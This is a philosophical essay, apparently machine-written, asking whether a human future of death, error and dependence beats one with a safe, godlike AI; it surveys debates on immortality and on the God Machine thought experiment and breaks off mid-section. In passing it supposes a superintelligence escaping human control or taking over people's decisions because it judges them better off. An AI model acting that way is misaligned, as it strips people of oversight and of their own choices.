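# Whether a fallible, mortal human future is better than one with godlike artificial intelligence

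## What the claim says and what it compares

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence far more capable than any person. Most of the public debate about this concerns safety, including whether the machines would do what people want and whether they might kill everyone. A different debate is about whether people should want such an AI even if it were harmless. Some philosophers, religious thinkers and essayists would refuse it, because they think limits are part of what makes human life valuable. Their opponents think that death and error are among the worst things in human life, and that a machine able to end them is worth wanting and perhaps worth some risk.

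The claim is that a future in which people still make mistakes, depend on one another and die is better than one that a godlike AI runs or transforms, even if that AI is safe and kind.

People now discuss this as a practical question. *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, from IANS, reports that on 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits meant to keep "super intelligence" operating as intended. Others discuss whether people should want it at all. *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, from The Hastings Center, discusses an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV writes of "a pivotal choice". In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence* (2026), Kim Dae-shik asks newspaper readers whether they want an intelligence greater than their own or a future in which humans still have a reason to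 exist.

### Godlike, superintelligent, aligned

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Godlike AI is a superintelligence that is also powerful enough to reshape the world, end most diseases and overrule or replace human decisions. A superintelligence that only proved theorems in a sealed room would leave most of human life unchanged, and hardly anyone in this dispute would object to it.

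The phrase "God-like AI" was popularized largely by Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay in the *Financial Times* by an investor who had backed more than fifty AI start-ups. Hogarth wanted a substitute for "AGI", artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. He thought a three-letter acronym didn't convey the scale of the technology. His God-like AI is a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. He meant the phrase as a warning, since he thought such a machine could escape human control and make humanity obsolete or extinct. When the essay circulated on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the phrase was sensational, and another answered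 that it refers only to properties people have traditionally associated with gods. That limited sense is the useful one here because it covers power without settling whether the AI is good.

American official usage is no guide here. An executive order, also of 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers the same systems that the statutory definition of AI already covered, which would include a chatbot on a government website.

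A godlike AI could replace human decisions without seizing power. Sigal Samuel's *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025), an article for the news site Vox, mentions that the AI might act on its own or people might feel compelled to defer to its better judgement. Kim illustrates this deference with a patient who asks why she must take a medicine and is told only that calculations beyond human comprehension recommend it. Nobody has forced her to take it, but she has no basis for disagreeing.

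An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or humanity want it to pursue, which is different from being kind. Conitzer's *Ant Aligned Humans* illustrates the difference by putting humans in the place of the superintelligence and ants in the place of humans. People who looked after ants according to human ideas of ant welfare would be taking good care of them, but they would be aligned with the ants only if they did what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts.

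### The offer

Suppose a godlike AI exists and everyone has good reason to believe it is safe. It offers to cure humanity of ageing and to take over the decisions people get wrong.

Many people would accept the cure but keep making the decisions themselves, and a few might refuse the cure and hand over the decisions. "Human limits" is a convenient name for mortality, fallibility and dependence on others, but an argument for keeping one doesn't justify keeping the others.

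The offer also raises a problem for the claim. If people truly value deciding for themselves, an aligned AI will leave decisions to them, so it is unclear what they would lose. One answer is that the AI might be kind without being aligned, and take over decisions because it judges that people would be better off. Another is that people might ask the AI to take over, get what they asked for, and realize too late what they had given up. People may also disagree about what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone, told Samuel that he would be broadly comfortable with a superintelligence taking grave moral decisions "if 80 percent of humanity would be 80 percent coherent" about what they would want if they knew everything it knew. Up to a fifth of humanity would then live under decisions they would reject even with that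 knowledge.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say a human future is better than one with godlike AI may mean any of three things, and they often switch between these meanings.

Some people who make this claim mean that the AI would probably be a disaster. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that smarter-than-human AI could bring cures far faster and that delaying it therefore appears to mean more deaths, but answers that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This objection gives no reason to value mortality or error, and it fails if the prediction about superintelligence is wrong.

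Others mean that something valuable would be lost even if the AI were safe and kind. Samuel illustrates this version of the claim with a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted on a legal question, calls down miracles and finally a voice from heaven, which confirms that he is right. Rabbi Yoshua replies that the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority overrules the voice. The sages hold that the decision is theirs, though they do not argue that the voice is lying or means them harm.

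The third meaning is loyalty: humans owe allegiance to a human future however it scores against the alternatives. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes an account of a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, when Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human. He offered no proof that humans would produce more happiness or better art than the digital minds, and the loyalty version doesn't require any. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, call the conflict an illusion because they think backing off from superintelligence is best both for people alive now and for the long-term future, including non-human minds. Their argument depends on expecting disaster, so it would not settle the disagreement between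 Musk and Page if the AI were safe.

Yudkowsky is the best evidence that the versions are independent. He expects disaster from any superintelligence built with present knowledge, yet he told Samuel that once people know how to build a safe one, they should build it, partly because he sees no other way for the species to outlive the sun. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also thinks the technology is dangerous, disagreed about the safe case. When Samuel asked whether he would accept an AI that worked out what people would want if they knew more, he said, "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty." Loyalty is also separable, and it supports human limits less than one might expect. A person who no longer ages is still human, so a loyal humanist could accept the cure for aging without being disloyal.

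Opinion polls don't separate these positions. Samuel cites a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which 64 percent of Americans wanted developers either to hold off on superintelligence until they can prove that it is safe and will stay under control, or never to build it. That figure combines people waiting for proof of safety, who are worried about disaster and might take the offer, with people who say "never" and could hold any of the three versions.

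Good writers also blur the distinction between opposing AI because it is dangerous and opposing it even if it were safe. In his 2023 essay *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, the American environmentalist McKibben considers programs that work out the structure of proteins and so speed up the search for drugs. He concedes that if ordinary human intelligence needs a generation or two longer, some people may die because a drug came too late, but he writes that erring on the side of avoiding extinction "seems mathematically sound". This argument justifies accepting those deaths only if AI is dangerous. A few paragraphs later he makes a claim about value, that humans are good enough and do not require improvement. If AI were safe, his case would rest on that claim alone.

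The loss version is the distinctive one, since people can fear disaster from any dangerous technology and feel loyalty to any group. It is also the hardest to defend, because its defenders have agreed that the AI works. They must name something that would vanish, show that the offer would make it vanish, and explain why keeping it is worth the lives that the cure would have saved.

### Limits as harms and limits as goods

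Human limits play two roles in the dispute. First, they provide the baseline for harm, since advocates measure the benefit of godlike AI by the deaths and blunders it would prevent. Hogarth quotes Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, hoping for cures for diseases like Alzheimer's. Hogarth wants the race to build such AI slowed, but he understands the hope. His sister Rosemary, a doctor, was diagnosed with an aggressive brain tumour in 2012 and died in 2015 while her family hoped that a new treatment might arrive in time. "I understand why people want to believe," he writes. If deaths like hers are the baseline, going without the AI is also dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

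The same limits may also be good, and the AI might remove them. McKibben says they are intrinsic to people and define them as human. Someone can consistently hold both views, at least about mortality, because each death may be bad for the person who dies while the turnover of generations is good for everyone else. Lichdar, a commenter on LessWrong, wants to die so that biological children can take over and finds something beautiful in that, yet does not mind research on extending life. A defender of mortality still has to say why people should die for a benefit that goes largely to others, particularly people who would rather not.

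Curing ageing and disease would remove less of human mortality than it seems to. Ageing is the bodily decline that makes a person likelier to die with each passing year. Vulnerability to death means that a fall, a bullet or one's own decision can end a life at any age. An AI that ended ageing and disease would give people medical immortality, a life that can still end by accident or choice. If each person then had a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal accident each year, average remaining life would be 1/0.001, or 1,000 years, and half of any group would be dead within about 693 years, since 0.999^693 is roughly one half. A godlike AI could presumably make accidents rarer still, so that choice became the usual cause of death.

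Being unable to die differs from medical immortality because a person could never end their life. Arguments that endless life would be unbearable apply directly to being unable to die. They apply to medical immortality only if a very long life would be unbearable even for someone who could end it.

"The decisions people get wrong" needs the same treatment. Fallibility is the human liability to be wrong about facts, to choose badly and to do wrong, and these call for different remedies:

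- A doctor misreads a scan. The AI can point out the factual error, and nobody has lost a decision.
- A patient understands the scan perfectly and puts off treatment out of dread, against her own considered wishes. To prevent the bad choice the AI must overrule her, or at least steer her.
- A surgeon conceals a botched operation. Here there is a victim, and anyone who defends the freedom to do wrong owes that victim an explanation.

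Some decisions may have no wrong answer for the AI to correct. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* describes a robot babysitter whom a child asks for ice cream. The robot must settle questions of nutrition and child psychology, and then weigh a sad child's comfort against the child's health. According to the essay, knowledge and computing power will continue to resolve scientific questions, but there is little reason to expect them to resolve questions about how to live. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Samuel interviewed, goes further. Chang says that a woman who wants to be both a nun and a mother has no best option, and has to commit herself to one life or the other. Chang expects a well-made AI to give no answer at such points and hand the choice back, which would leave some of the most important decisions to people.

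Dependence is a human limit that godlike AI would shift more than remove. People who never grow frail would need fewer carers, but people who hand over their decisions would need the AI, so they would mainly lose their need for one another.

Finally, a limit can have instrumental value, meaning it is worth having as a means to something else, or final value, meaning it is worth having for its own sake. *What kind of AI god should we create*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether people who left hard decisions to an AI would lose the chance to learn from their mistakes, and whether they would lose dignity. Learning is usually a means, and a godlike AI might teach the same lessons with less harm. Dignity seems more like a final value, which nothing else could replace.

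In an intermediate case, the limit is neither a means nor precious in itself, but is part of something that is precious in itself. McKibben's example is the marathon, since a runner who only wanted to cover the distance quickly could drive. *Why nobody worries about the best case scenario around AI*, another LessWrong post, bases its whole case on this pattern. It argues that a chess player who could no longer lose would soon stop playing, and that a life that could not go wrong would therefore be "miserable perfection". The claim about chess is convincing. But the post does not explain why a life that can go wrong must include the possibility of dying of a brain tumour, when people can lose at chess without anyone dying of one.

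## The case for mortality

Anyone who thinks mortality is good must say what death itself contributes, because being able to fail, as a chess player can lose a game, doesn't obviously require being able to die. The modern argument began in 1973 with Bernard Williams's *The Makropulos Case*, an essay on "what a good thing it is" that people are not immortal. Williams and most of the philosophers who followed him think having to die is good for the person who dies. Others think much of the benefit goes to the people who come afterwards.

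### Elina Makropulos and the end of desire

Williams borrowed his heroine from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos's father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her, and she has stayed the same age for about three hundred years. By the time of the play she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses the next dose and dies.

Williams distinguishes between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire assumes that one will go on living. A hospital patient may want painkillers because she expects to be alive tomorrow, even if she wishes she would not be. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to go on living, as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up can. Someone who has lost all her categorical desires may still have conditional ones, such as wanting lunch, but on Williams's view these give her no reason to continue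 living.

His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A longer life is worth wanting only if categorical desires carry the person into it.
2. A person with a settled character can care about only a limited range of things.
3. Given enough time, she will exhaust them, and her categorical desires will run out.
4. She could escape by acquiring a new character with new desires, but then the future person would have too little to do with her present self for her to want that future.

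An immortal would therefore end up either bored or, in the sense that matters, someone else.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer attacked the third step in 1994. He said some pleasures are self-exhausting. A man who climbs a mountain only to prove that he can has no reason to climb it again. Other pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, are repeatable. According to a 2020 summary of his article on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, nobody should repeat these pleasures mechanically, but with suitable spacing there is no good reason to think they must wear out, even in an infinite life.

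Twenty years later, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) developed the reply in *Immortality and Boredom*. They quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. This is a poor example, because Williams had set aside desires that, like thirst, come with being alive and give hardly anyone a reason to stay alive. Their better examples are desires directed at something other than one's own experience. A doctor who wants to cure diseases will probably not run out of them, since new viruses and bacteria keep appearing. A reader who sets out to finish every interesting novel will find that people have written more in the meantime, and that the old ones seem different after another fifty years of experience. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's side imagines life as a library with a fixed number of books.

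An immortal person might run out of new books, but might also stop caring about new ones. Shelly Kagan, another philosopher who sides with Williams, imagines someone who has done mathematics for a million years and no longer cares about problems she has never seen. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people don't tire of friendship in this way, because friendship is not a matter of collecting insights. That seems right about friendship as people know it now, but whether it would still be right after ten thousand friends probably depends on the person. Connie Rosati, whom they quote, observes that some people find almost everything interesting and others are easily bored, which would make tedium depend on temperament and circumstances.

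Nobody has evidence that would settle this. The oldest person on record died at 122, so any claim about the five-hundredth year of a life extrapolates from much shorter ones. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side of the dispute has firm grounds for its claims. Gorman builds the best version of Williams's argument and reaches a weaker conclusion than Williams did: some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

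That advice is sound for a choice that nobody can reverse. *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (New Statesman, 2019) imagines such a choice, with an irreversible elixir and no possibility of suicide. Makropulos, by contrast, had to keep taking her elixir, and she stopped when her life went bad. She lived about three centuries longer than her contemporaries and died when she chose. Her story is a good reason to refuse an elixir that never wears off, but a much weaker reason to refuse the one she had.

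### The person at the other end

Offering an exit from immortality is a weaker reply to Williams's fourth step. If a person can escape boredom only by becoming someone else, she may have no reason to accept immortality, even if her successor is perfectly happy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) mentions the idea of avoiding boredom by "recycling" categorical desires. After enough time, people might forget that they had satisfied a desire and enjoy pursuing it again. This makes the problem worse, because someone who forgets that much has also lost much of what connected her to her earlier life.

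But Williams's standard would also count against lives of ordinary length. A girl of ten has little in common with the woman she will be at seventy. She can't imagine that woman's concerns and might find them dull. Yet nobody concludes from this that she would do just as well to die at forty.

Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, explains why the change need not matter. At any time, a person tries to keep only a limited stretch of her life coherent. She keeps recent promises, plans a few years or decades ahead, and feels little pressure to live up to what she wanted as a child. Ferrero calls this stretch a horizon of integration. As it moves along with her, old commitments drop out and new ones enter. Each horizon overlaps with the next, and nothing in the process itself requires it to end. A woman of three hundred might share nothing with herself at nine hundred, but at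 every point between the two she would have plans for the coming years.

Williams's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. A person considering the offer today may reasonably care little about her ninth century, just as she might care little about a distant descendant, so the later centuries are a smaller benefit to her now. But this gives her no reason to die when she reaches them, because her desires will have changed by then.

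### Scarce time

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that death is reasonable to fear but also necessary, since living forever would in a sense not count as living. He worries that people with unlimited time might be unable to value things as humans do, and this concerns him more than boredom.

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher restates Scheffler's informal reasons as an argument with premises. Much of what people value depends on the tacit assumption that life will end and could end at any time. A life that could not end would therefore lose much of what people value, and it is unclear whether such a life would still be human.

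Scheffler supports the main premise in three ways. He points out that people measure success by stages of life, so learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for an adult. He thinks ideas like danger, illness, safety and health get much of their content from the knowledge that people can and eventually will die. And he thinks decisions matter because time is limited, so choosing one thing means giving up another. Todd May, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote at length on the same theme, became a philosopher when he might have become a novelist. If he were immortal, he could be one and then the other, and he would be spared a painful kind of regret. But he thinks friendships and families would also become less serious, because "there would always be time."

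Ferrero replies that Scheffler and May have confused limited time with scarce opportunities. Opportunities are scarce, in his sense, when a choice permanently rules out at least one alternative and nothing equivalent ever replaces it. They are abundant when every option a person passes up has an equivalent or comes round again, she has room for mistakes and delays, and she has the ability and time to go through all the options in any order. Mortality is neither necessary nor sufficient for scarcity. A mortal who died only after doing everything open to her would never have faced it, while an immortal could face it every day, because a friend's wedding takes place once no matter how long the guests live. An immortal May could take up fiction after four centuries of philosophy, but he couldn't write the novel he would have written at thirty.

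Ferrero also denies that danger and loss depend on death. Pain would still hurt someone who would never die, and a friend's betrayal would hurt her no less than it would hurt a mortal.

Ferrero conjectures that an immortal agent's possible paths might keep branching forever, so that the ones she passed up never come back. If so, this would answer the objection that every missed chance would eventually return in infinite time. He admits he can't prove that such a life is conceivable, and hopes only to shift the burden of proof to those who say it isn't. He also allows that an endless life with scarce opportunities might still be undesirable if every good thing in it eventually lost its appeal, so his argument, if it works, answers Scheffler but not Williams.

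The offer of medical immortality is simpler to assess because Scheffler was not arguing about it. *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben, 2026) quotes a note in which Scheffler says he assumes that a person either actually dies or is "subject to no risk of death at any time". In another note he grants that some forms of temporal scarcity would remain under immortality. Danaher makes the same observation about Scheffler's target, but thinks part of the argument still applies to medical immortality. He thinks that if people could die only by their own decision, their ideas of safety and harm would change a good deal. He compares this to a bet in which people trade familiar values for unfamiliar ones.

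Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think the risk of a fatal accident would be enough to keep people motivated even if they were medically immortal, meaning immune to ageing and disease. They cite the longevity researcher Steven Austad, who calculated in 2010 that such people would live 5,775 years on average. Any of them might still die in a car accident tomorrow, so they couldn't assume that they would always have more time.

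This is true, but the risk of a fatal accident gives people little reason to hurry. An average of 5,775 years means a chance of death of about 1 in 5,775 each year, so someone who puts off writing her novel until next year has a less than 0.02 percent chance of dying first. If the risk stays constant, she never gets closer to a deadline, and at the age of four thousand she can still expect another 5,775 years on average. By contrast, a woman of seventy with an ordinary lifespan who wants to write a novel knows that she had better begin. Ferrero's answer is better because weddings, childhoods and friendships have deadlines of their own.

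The argument from stages is the weakest of Scheffler's three. Oskam and Buben point out that people grow gradually from one stage into the next, and that what each stage calls for has varied with culture and history. They borrow the philosopher Chappell's image of a life as a long rope whose overlapping strands are its projects. Death cuts the rope while several strands are still running. An endless life would have no middle age, but people could still be students, new parents or beginners at the cello, and they might be beginners more often than they are now.

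### What Kass says mortality gives

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, wrote the best-known defence of mortality by someone who wants medicine to leave the human lifespan alone. His essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), published in the religious magazine *First Things*, takes its title from the Jewish toast "to life". Kass defends the limit on a full life, but not the death of children or young adults. He also says that he sees no virtue in the particular event of anyone's death, which makes his position delicate, because the limit takes effect only through particular deaths.

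Kass lists four benefits of mortality, and he tests only one of them, which he calls interest and engagement, against a modest extension of life. He asks whether, if people lived just twenty years longer, professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 percent more tennis, and whether parents whose last child has left for college would want ten more years of raising a family. His point is close to what Nick Bostrom calls the full cup view, that life beyond roughly seventy years adds little value for the person living it.

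A longer life can bring more happiness even if happiness doesn't grow in proportion to years. A quarter more life would still be worth having if it brought only a tenth more happiness. And if the years from eighty to a hundred add little because a tennis player has already enjoyed his tennis, the years from sixty to eighty may add little for the same reason. Few people would accept that as grounds for letting healthy people die at sixty.

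Kass next argues that mortality makes people serious. He thinks many people need a deadline to do anything worthwhile, and he points to Homer's gods, who are immortal and frivolous. He grants that the desire to understand may not need a deadline and that the best friendships may be able to grow indefinitely, but he suspects that these are rare exceptions. They are also the standard examples on the other side. 1000-Word Philosophy, for instance, offers scientific curiosity and the cultivation of love and friendship as desires that might never run out. Both sides accept that such exceptions exist, but they disagree about how common they are.

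The third benefit is beauty and love. Kass asks whether flowers would be as beautiful if they didn't wither. Perhaps not, but they would still wither every year for a person who lived a thousand years. He also asks how deeply one deathless being could love another. The question has force if neither can lose the other, but people with medical immortality could still be killed by a falling tree or separate after a quarrel.

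Finally, Kass argues that people can be noble because they can spend their lives, or give them up, for something better than survival, and that "the immortals cannot be noble." This is a good argument against being unable to die, but it fails against medical immortality, because people could still die. A firefighter who ran into a burning building would be risking a thousand years instead of forty. A more plausible worry is that people with so much to lose would stop taking such risks. A timid society would be a real loss, but it would result from how people responded to long life, and they might respond differently.

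The list rests on Kass's view that people who long for immortality really want wholeness, wisdom or God, which no number of extra years could provide. He may be right, and if so, people who seek salvation in medical immortality would be disappointed. But the extra years could still be worth having, particularly for someone who has not found wisdom by eighty and is seeking it.

### Odysseus and Nussbaum

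Kass ends his list with a scene from the *Odyssey*. The nymph Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal if he stays with her as lord of her household. Her island is free of hardship, and Odysseus admits that she is more beautiful than his wife, Penelope, but he refuses the offer and sails for home.

Martha Nussbaum also wrote about this scene, and took Odysseus to be choosing a human life, with its risks and an ageing wife, over a god's. But Calypso offered him immortality only if he stayed on her island, without his home or family. The reason he gives in the speech that Kass quotes is that he longs to go home, and he never says that he wants to die there. His refusal therefore doesn't show whether he would have turned down immortality in Ithaca if Penelope could have it too. A cure for ageing that everyone could take would be closer to that offer.

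Nussbaum once argued for mortality on grounds similar to Scheffler's. In a 1994 passage that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, she connected the intensity with which people raise children, love and work to their awareness "that our opportunities are finite". According to a note in Ferrero's paper, she recanted in 1999 and again in 2013. Her change of mind doesn't refute the earlier argument, though it should make people hesitate to cite her for it. One can also accept her observation about intensity without drawing any conclusion about death, because even an immortal parent could raise a particular child only once.

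### Making room

The remaining argument is that mortality benefits other people. Kass calls children "life's answer to mortality" and says that the old must decline and make way if the young are to flourish. He also thinks the deaths of the old are less regrettable than they might hope. After enough years, he says, little surprises most people and injustice no longer makes them angry. He blames this on experience more than on failing bodies, so a cure for ageing would not prevent it.

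The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related case in a 1991 lecture in Amsterdam, published the next year as *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*. He argued that death is necessary for natality, the continual arrival of new people who see the world for the first time, and that no amount of experience can replace that first sight. Jonas took the idea of natality from Hannah Arendt, as Hiroshi Toya (戸谷) explains in *未来の複数性への責任*. Arendt had used it to account for human plurality in politics, and Jonas made it a condition of responsibility towards the future. He also thought that a mind has limited room for memories, so someone who lived long enough would have to either lose her past or live in it, a version of Williams's dilemma.

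If a population stays the same size, longer lives mean fewer children. Births must equal deaths, so the number of births each year is the population divided by the average lifespan. A steady population of eight billion people who live to eighty has 100 million births a year, and a quarter of its members are under twenty. If they live to 150, births fall to 53 million a year and the share under twenty falls to about 13 percent. If they live to a thousand, there are only 8 million births a year and one person in fifty is under twenty, so many towns would have hardly any children.

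Several things could soften this. The population might grow, at least for a while, and a godlike AI might make room for far more people than the earth now supports. Old people could also give up their posts while still alive. A university that wants new ideas, for example, can limit how long anyone holds a chair. Kass's claim about stale eyes is uncertain as well. Everyone he could have observed growing weary was also growing old, so nobody knows how much of the weariness comes from having lived many years and how much from an aging body.

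Even so, this argument is the best one against medical immortality. It doesn't depend on anyone becoming bored, it holds even though people would still die in accidents, and it gets stronger as medicine and safety improve. Its difficulty is moral, because the people who would make way are alive and mostly don't want to die, while many of the people who would benefit do not yet exist. Kass would say that making way is part of a good life, since a person devoted to her children wants them to take her place. That can explain why somebody would decline the cure, but it is a weak reason to give somebody who has no children or who wants to see how theirs turn out.

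### 150 years, a thousand, and no limit

Longer lives affect the arguments differently. The birth figures below assume a steady population of eight billion, and the figure for life without a limit uses Austad's average lifespan of 5,775 years.

| Argument | 150 years | 1,000 years | No limit, but able to die | Unable to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedium | Little force for people in good health | Some people would probably tire of life | More would tire, but they could leave | Severe, since nobody could leave |
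| A changed self | Not much worse than now | One's last centuries matter less to one today | The same, for a growing part of the life | A person commits a stranger to living forever |
| Scarce time | The final deadline remains | The deadline is remote for most of life | No final deadline, but missed chances are still lost | Mortal danger disappears; some chances may still be lost |
| Sacrifice | A person can give up more than now | Much more | More still | Nobody can give their life |
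| Room for newcomers | 53 million births a year | 8 million | About 1.4 million | None |

If people lived to 150, almost nothing would be left of the case for mortality except Kass's doubts about tennis and a noticeable fall in births. People have also adapted to a large increase in life expectancy before. In the most developed countries it rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 76 by the end of the century, according to figures that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote. These figures support their side a little less than they appear to, because much of the rise came from fewer children dying rather than adults living longer, but nothing in them suggests that longer lives made people lose their sense of purpose.

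A lifespan of a thousand years is harder to judge. Tedium becomes a serious possibility, and so does a world run by people who formed their opinions six centuries ago. If lifespan has no limit, which arguments apply depends on whether people can still die. Kass's point about nobility and Scheffler's point about danger apply only to people who cannot die, and Williams's tedium becomes frightening only for them. The loss of newcomers and the loss of an approaching deadline also count against medical immortality, under which people can still die.

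### Eighty, or a time of one's choosing

Someone who accepted the cure could still die at eighty if she wanted to. A defender of mortality therefore has to explain why she is better off without that choice.

The most interesting argument is that people would find it hard to choose death without natural decline. Kass quotes Montaigne, who noticed that illness loosened his attachment to life, and argues that gradual decline makes death acceptable. Without it, death "would always be untimely", however late it came. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009), a blog post that builds on Kass, expresses doubt that an act of will could ever replace natural necessity. On this view, people who were free to choose death would almost never do so, and they would fear it more than people do now.

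Some of this is convincing. Choosing to die is a heavy decision, and a person would have to tell her children she had made it. She might make it during a depression that would have lifted, and lose centuries of life. Or she might keep living out of habit after her life had stopped being any good.

But the argument proves less than it seems to. If a healthy woman of ninety does not want to die because she is enjoying her life, that is evidence that death would be bad for her. And if decline reconciles people to death, then Kass is defending decline as well as a limit on lifespan. People would have to go through years of frailty so that they minded less about losing a life that frailty had already spoiled. Anyone who wants that could presumably refuse anti-ageing treatment at any age.

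A second argument for mortality is that each person might reasonably choose to live another century, but those choices together could produce a world with too few children and too many incumbents. Kass reports that several people have predicted such a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone takes a benefit and the combined effect cancels it. This could justify limiting how long people live, or limiting how long they hold power, which would be a much smaller sacrifice.

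The case for mortality could not justify a lifespan of eighty years in particular. Kass complains that people who want a longer life can't say how many extra years would be reasonable or name a principle for deciding, but defenders of a limit have the same trouble. He gives the natural span as ninety, or a hundred for the strong. Nothing in Williams, Scheffler or Jonas supports a particular number either, and none of their arguments shows that dying at about eighty is better for a person than dying when she chooses. The argument from newcomers might show that everyone should die eventually, but its defenders would still have to say when, and who would enforce this on people who want to go on living.

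## The case for being free to make mistakes

Someone who accepts an AI's cure for ageing must still decide whether to let the AI take over the decisions people get wrong. Those who would refuse usually think that people lose something when they can no longer make mistakes, not that mistakes are good. Philosophers have tested this view since 2012 with a thought experiment about an imaginary machine.

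### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Savulescu and Persson describe a world in 2050 where scientists can read and control individual human neurons. A worldwide network sends the readings to the most powerful computer ever built, the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

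The machine almost never intervenes. It acts only when someone has formed an intention to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, and would otherwise certainly carry it out. The would-be murderer then changes his mind, feels that he has thought better of it, and credits his moral education. Small lies don't trigger the machine. People in the story disagree about whether it should also stop adultery and cheating in exams, and the machine decides to block only acts that would have sent someone to prison. The prisons then close. *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, by Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, considerably improves the story by having a government make that decision.

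Savulescu and Persson think people in this world lose little freedom worth having. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their point that the law already forbids serious crime on pain of punishment. On their view, the machine makes impossible only what people were already not free to do, and the absence of victims outweighs any loss. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) concede that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break laws. They also think any interference with freedom is bad in itself, so they restrict the machine to preventing grave wrongs.

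People could also connect themselves to the machine voluntarily, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he begged the sailors to untie him, they respected his earlier wishes by refusing. But as Savulescu and Persson admit, criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so a society that wanted to end crime would have to connect some people against their will, which the two also accept.

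### Harris and the freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris had already objected to their earlier proposal to make people morally better by biological means, and to make this compulsory if the means were safe. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris takes this to mean that God could have made people unable to fall only by taking away their freedom. Without that freedom, Harris says, good cannot be a choice: "There is no virtue in doing what you must."

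Harris wants people to remain able to do wrong, but he would gladly be rid of factual error. In the same paper, he wants people to become cleverer as fast as possible, because every delay in science means deaths that new discoveries might have prevented.

His objection combines a claim about virtue with a stronger one about freedom. Persson and Savulescu answer the claim about virtue with a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to choose rightly if you were about to choose wrongly, but you choose rightly for ordinary reasons and it stays idle. It is hard to see why you would deserve less praise than someone without the mechanism. Most people never come close to committing murder, so the God Machine would never intervene and their decency would still be their own. Many good people also could not bring themselves to torture a child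 under any circumstances, and nobody thinks less of them for it.

Because the machine acts without anyone noticing, a man who was about to commit murder but didn't could never know whether he had stopped himself or the machine had stopped him.

Harris does better on freedom. Two examples in *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) show that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. In the first, the authorities secretly cancel your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but you have still lost something. In the second, seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable. If the God Machine swapped the drugs for sugar pills, these people would lose control over their deaths even if they never took the pills.

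But the examples are convincing partly because a person may legitimately want to travel or decide how to die. A woman who can no longer commit murder has also lost an option, and it is hard to say what it was worth to her. Persson and Savulescu reply that no right to autonomy includes committing atrocities, and that any good in the freedom to commit them is tiny compared with the harm to the victims.

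*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* also points out that Harris wavers between protecting freedom of choice and freedom of action. The distinction matters because locking up a violent man takes away his freedom to act but leaves his mind alone. The God Machine alters his mind, which some people would find worse than prison.

Harris also complains that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that some lessons are not worth the harm involved. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Ivan is complaining about God, and *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* observes that theists often answer such complaints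 with the free-will defence, which holds that the freedom to do evil is valuable enough to justify the evil people do with it. Anyone who rejects the God Machine for Harris's reason needs a similar defence, and would have to use it to justify the girl's suffering to her.

### From murder to a bad marriage

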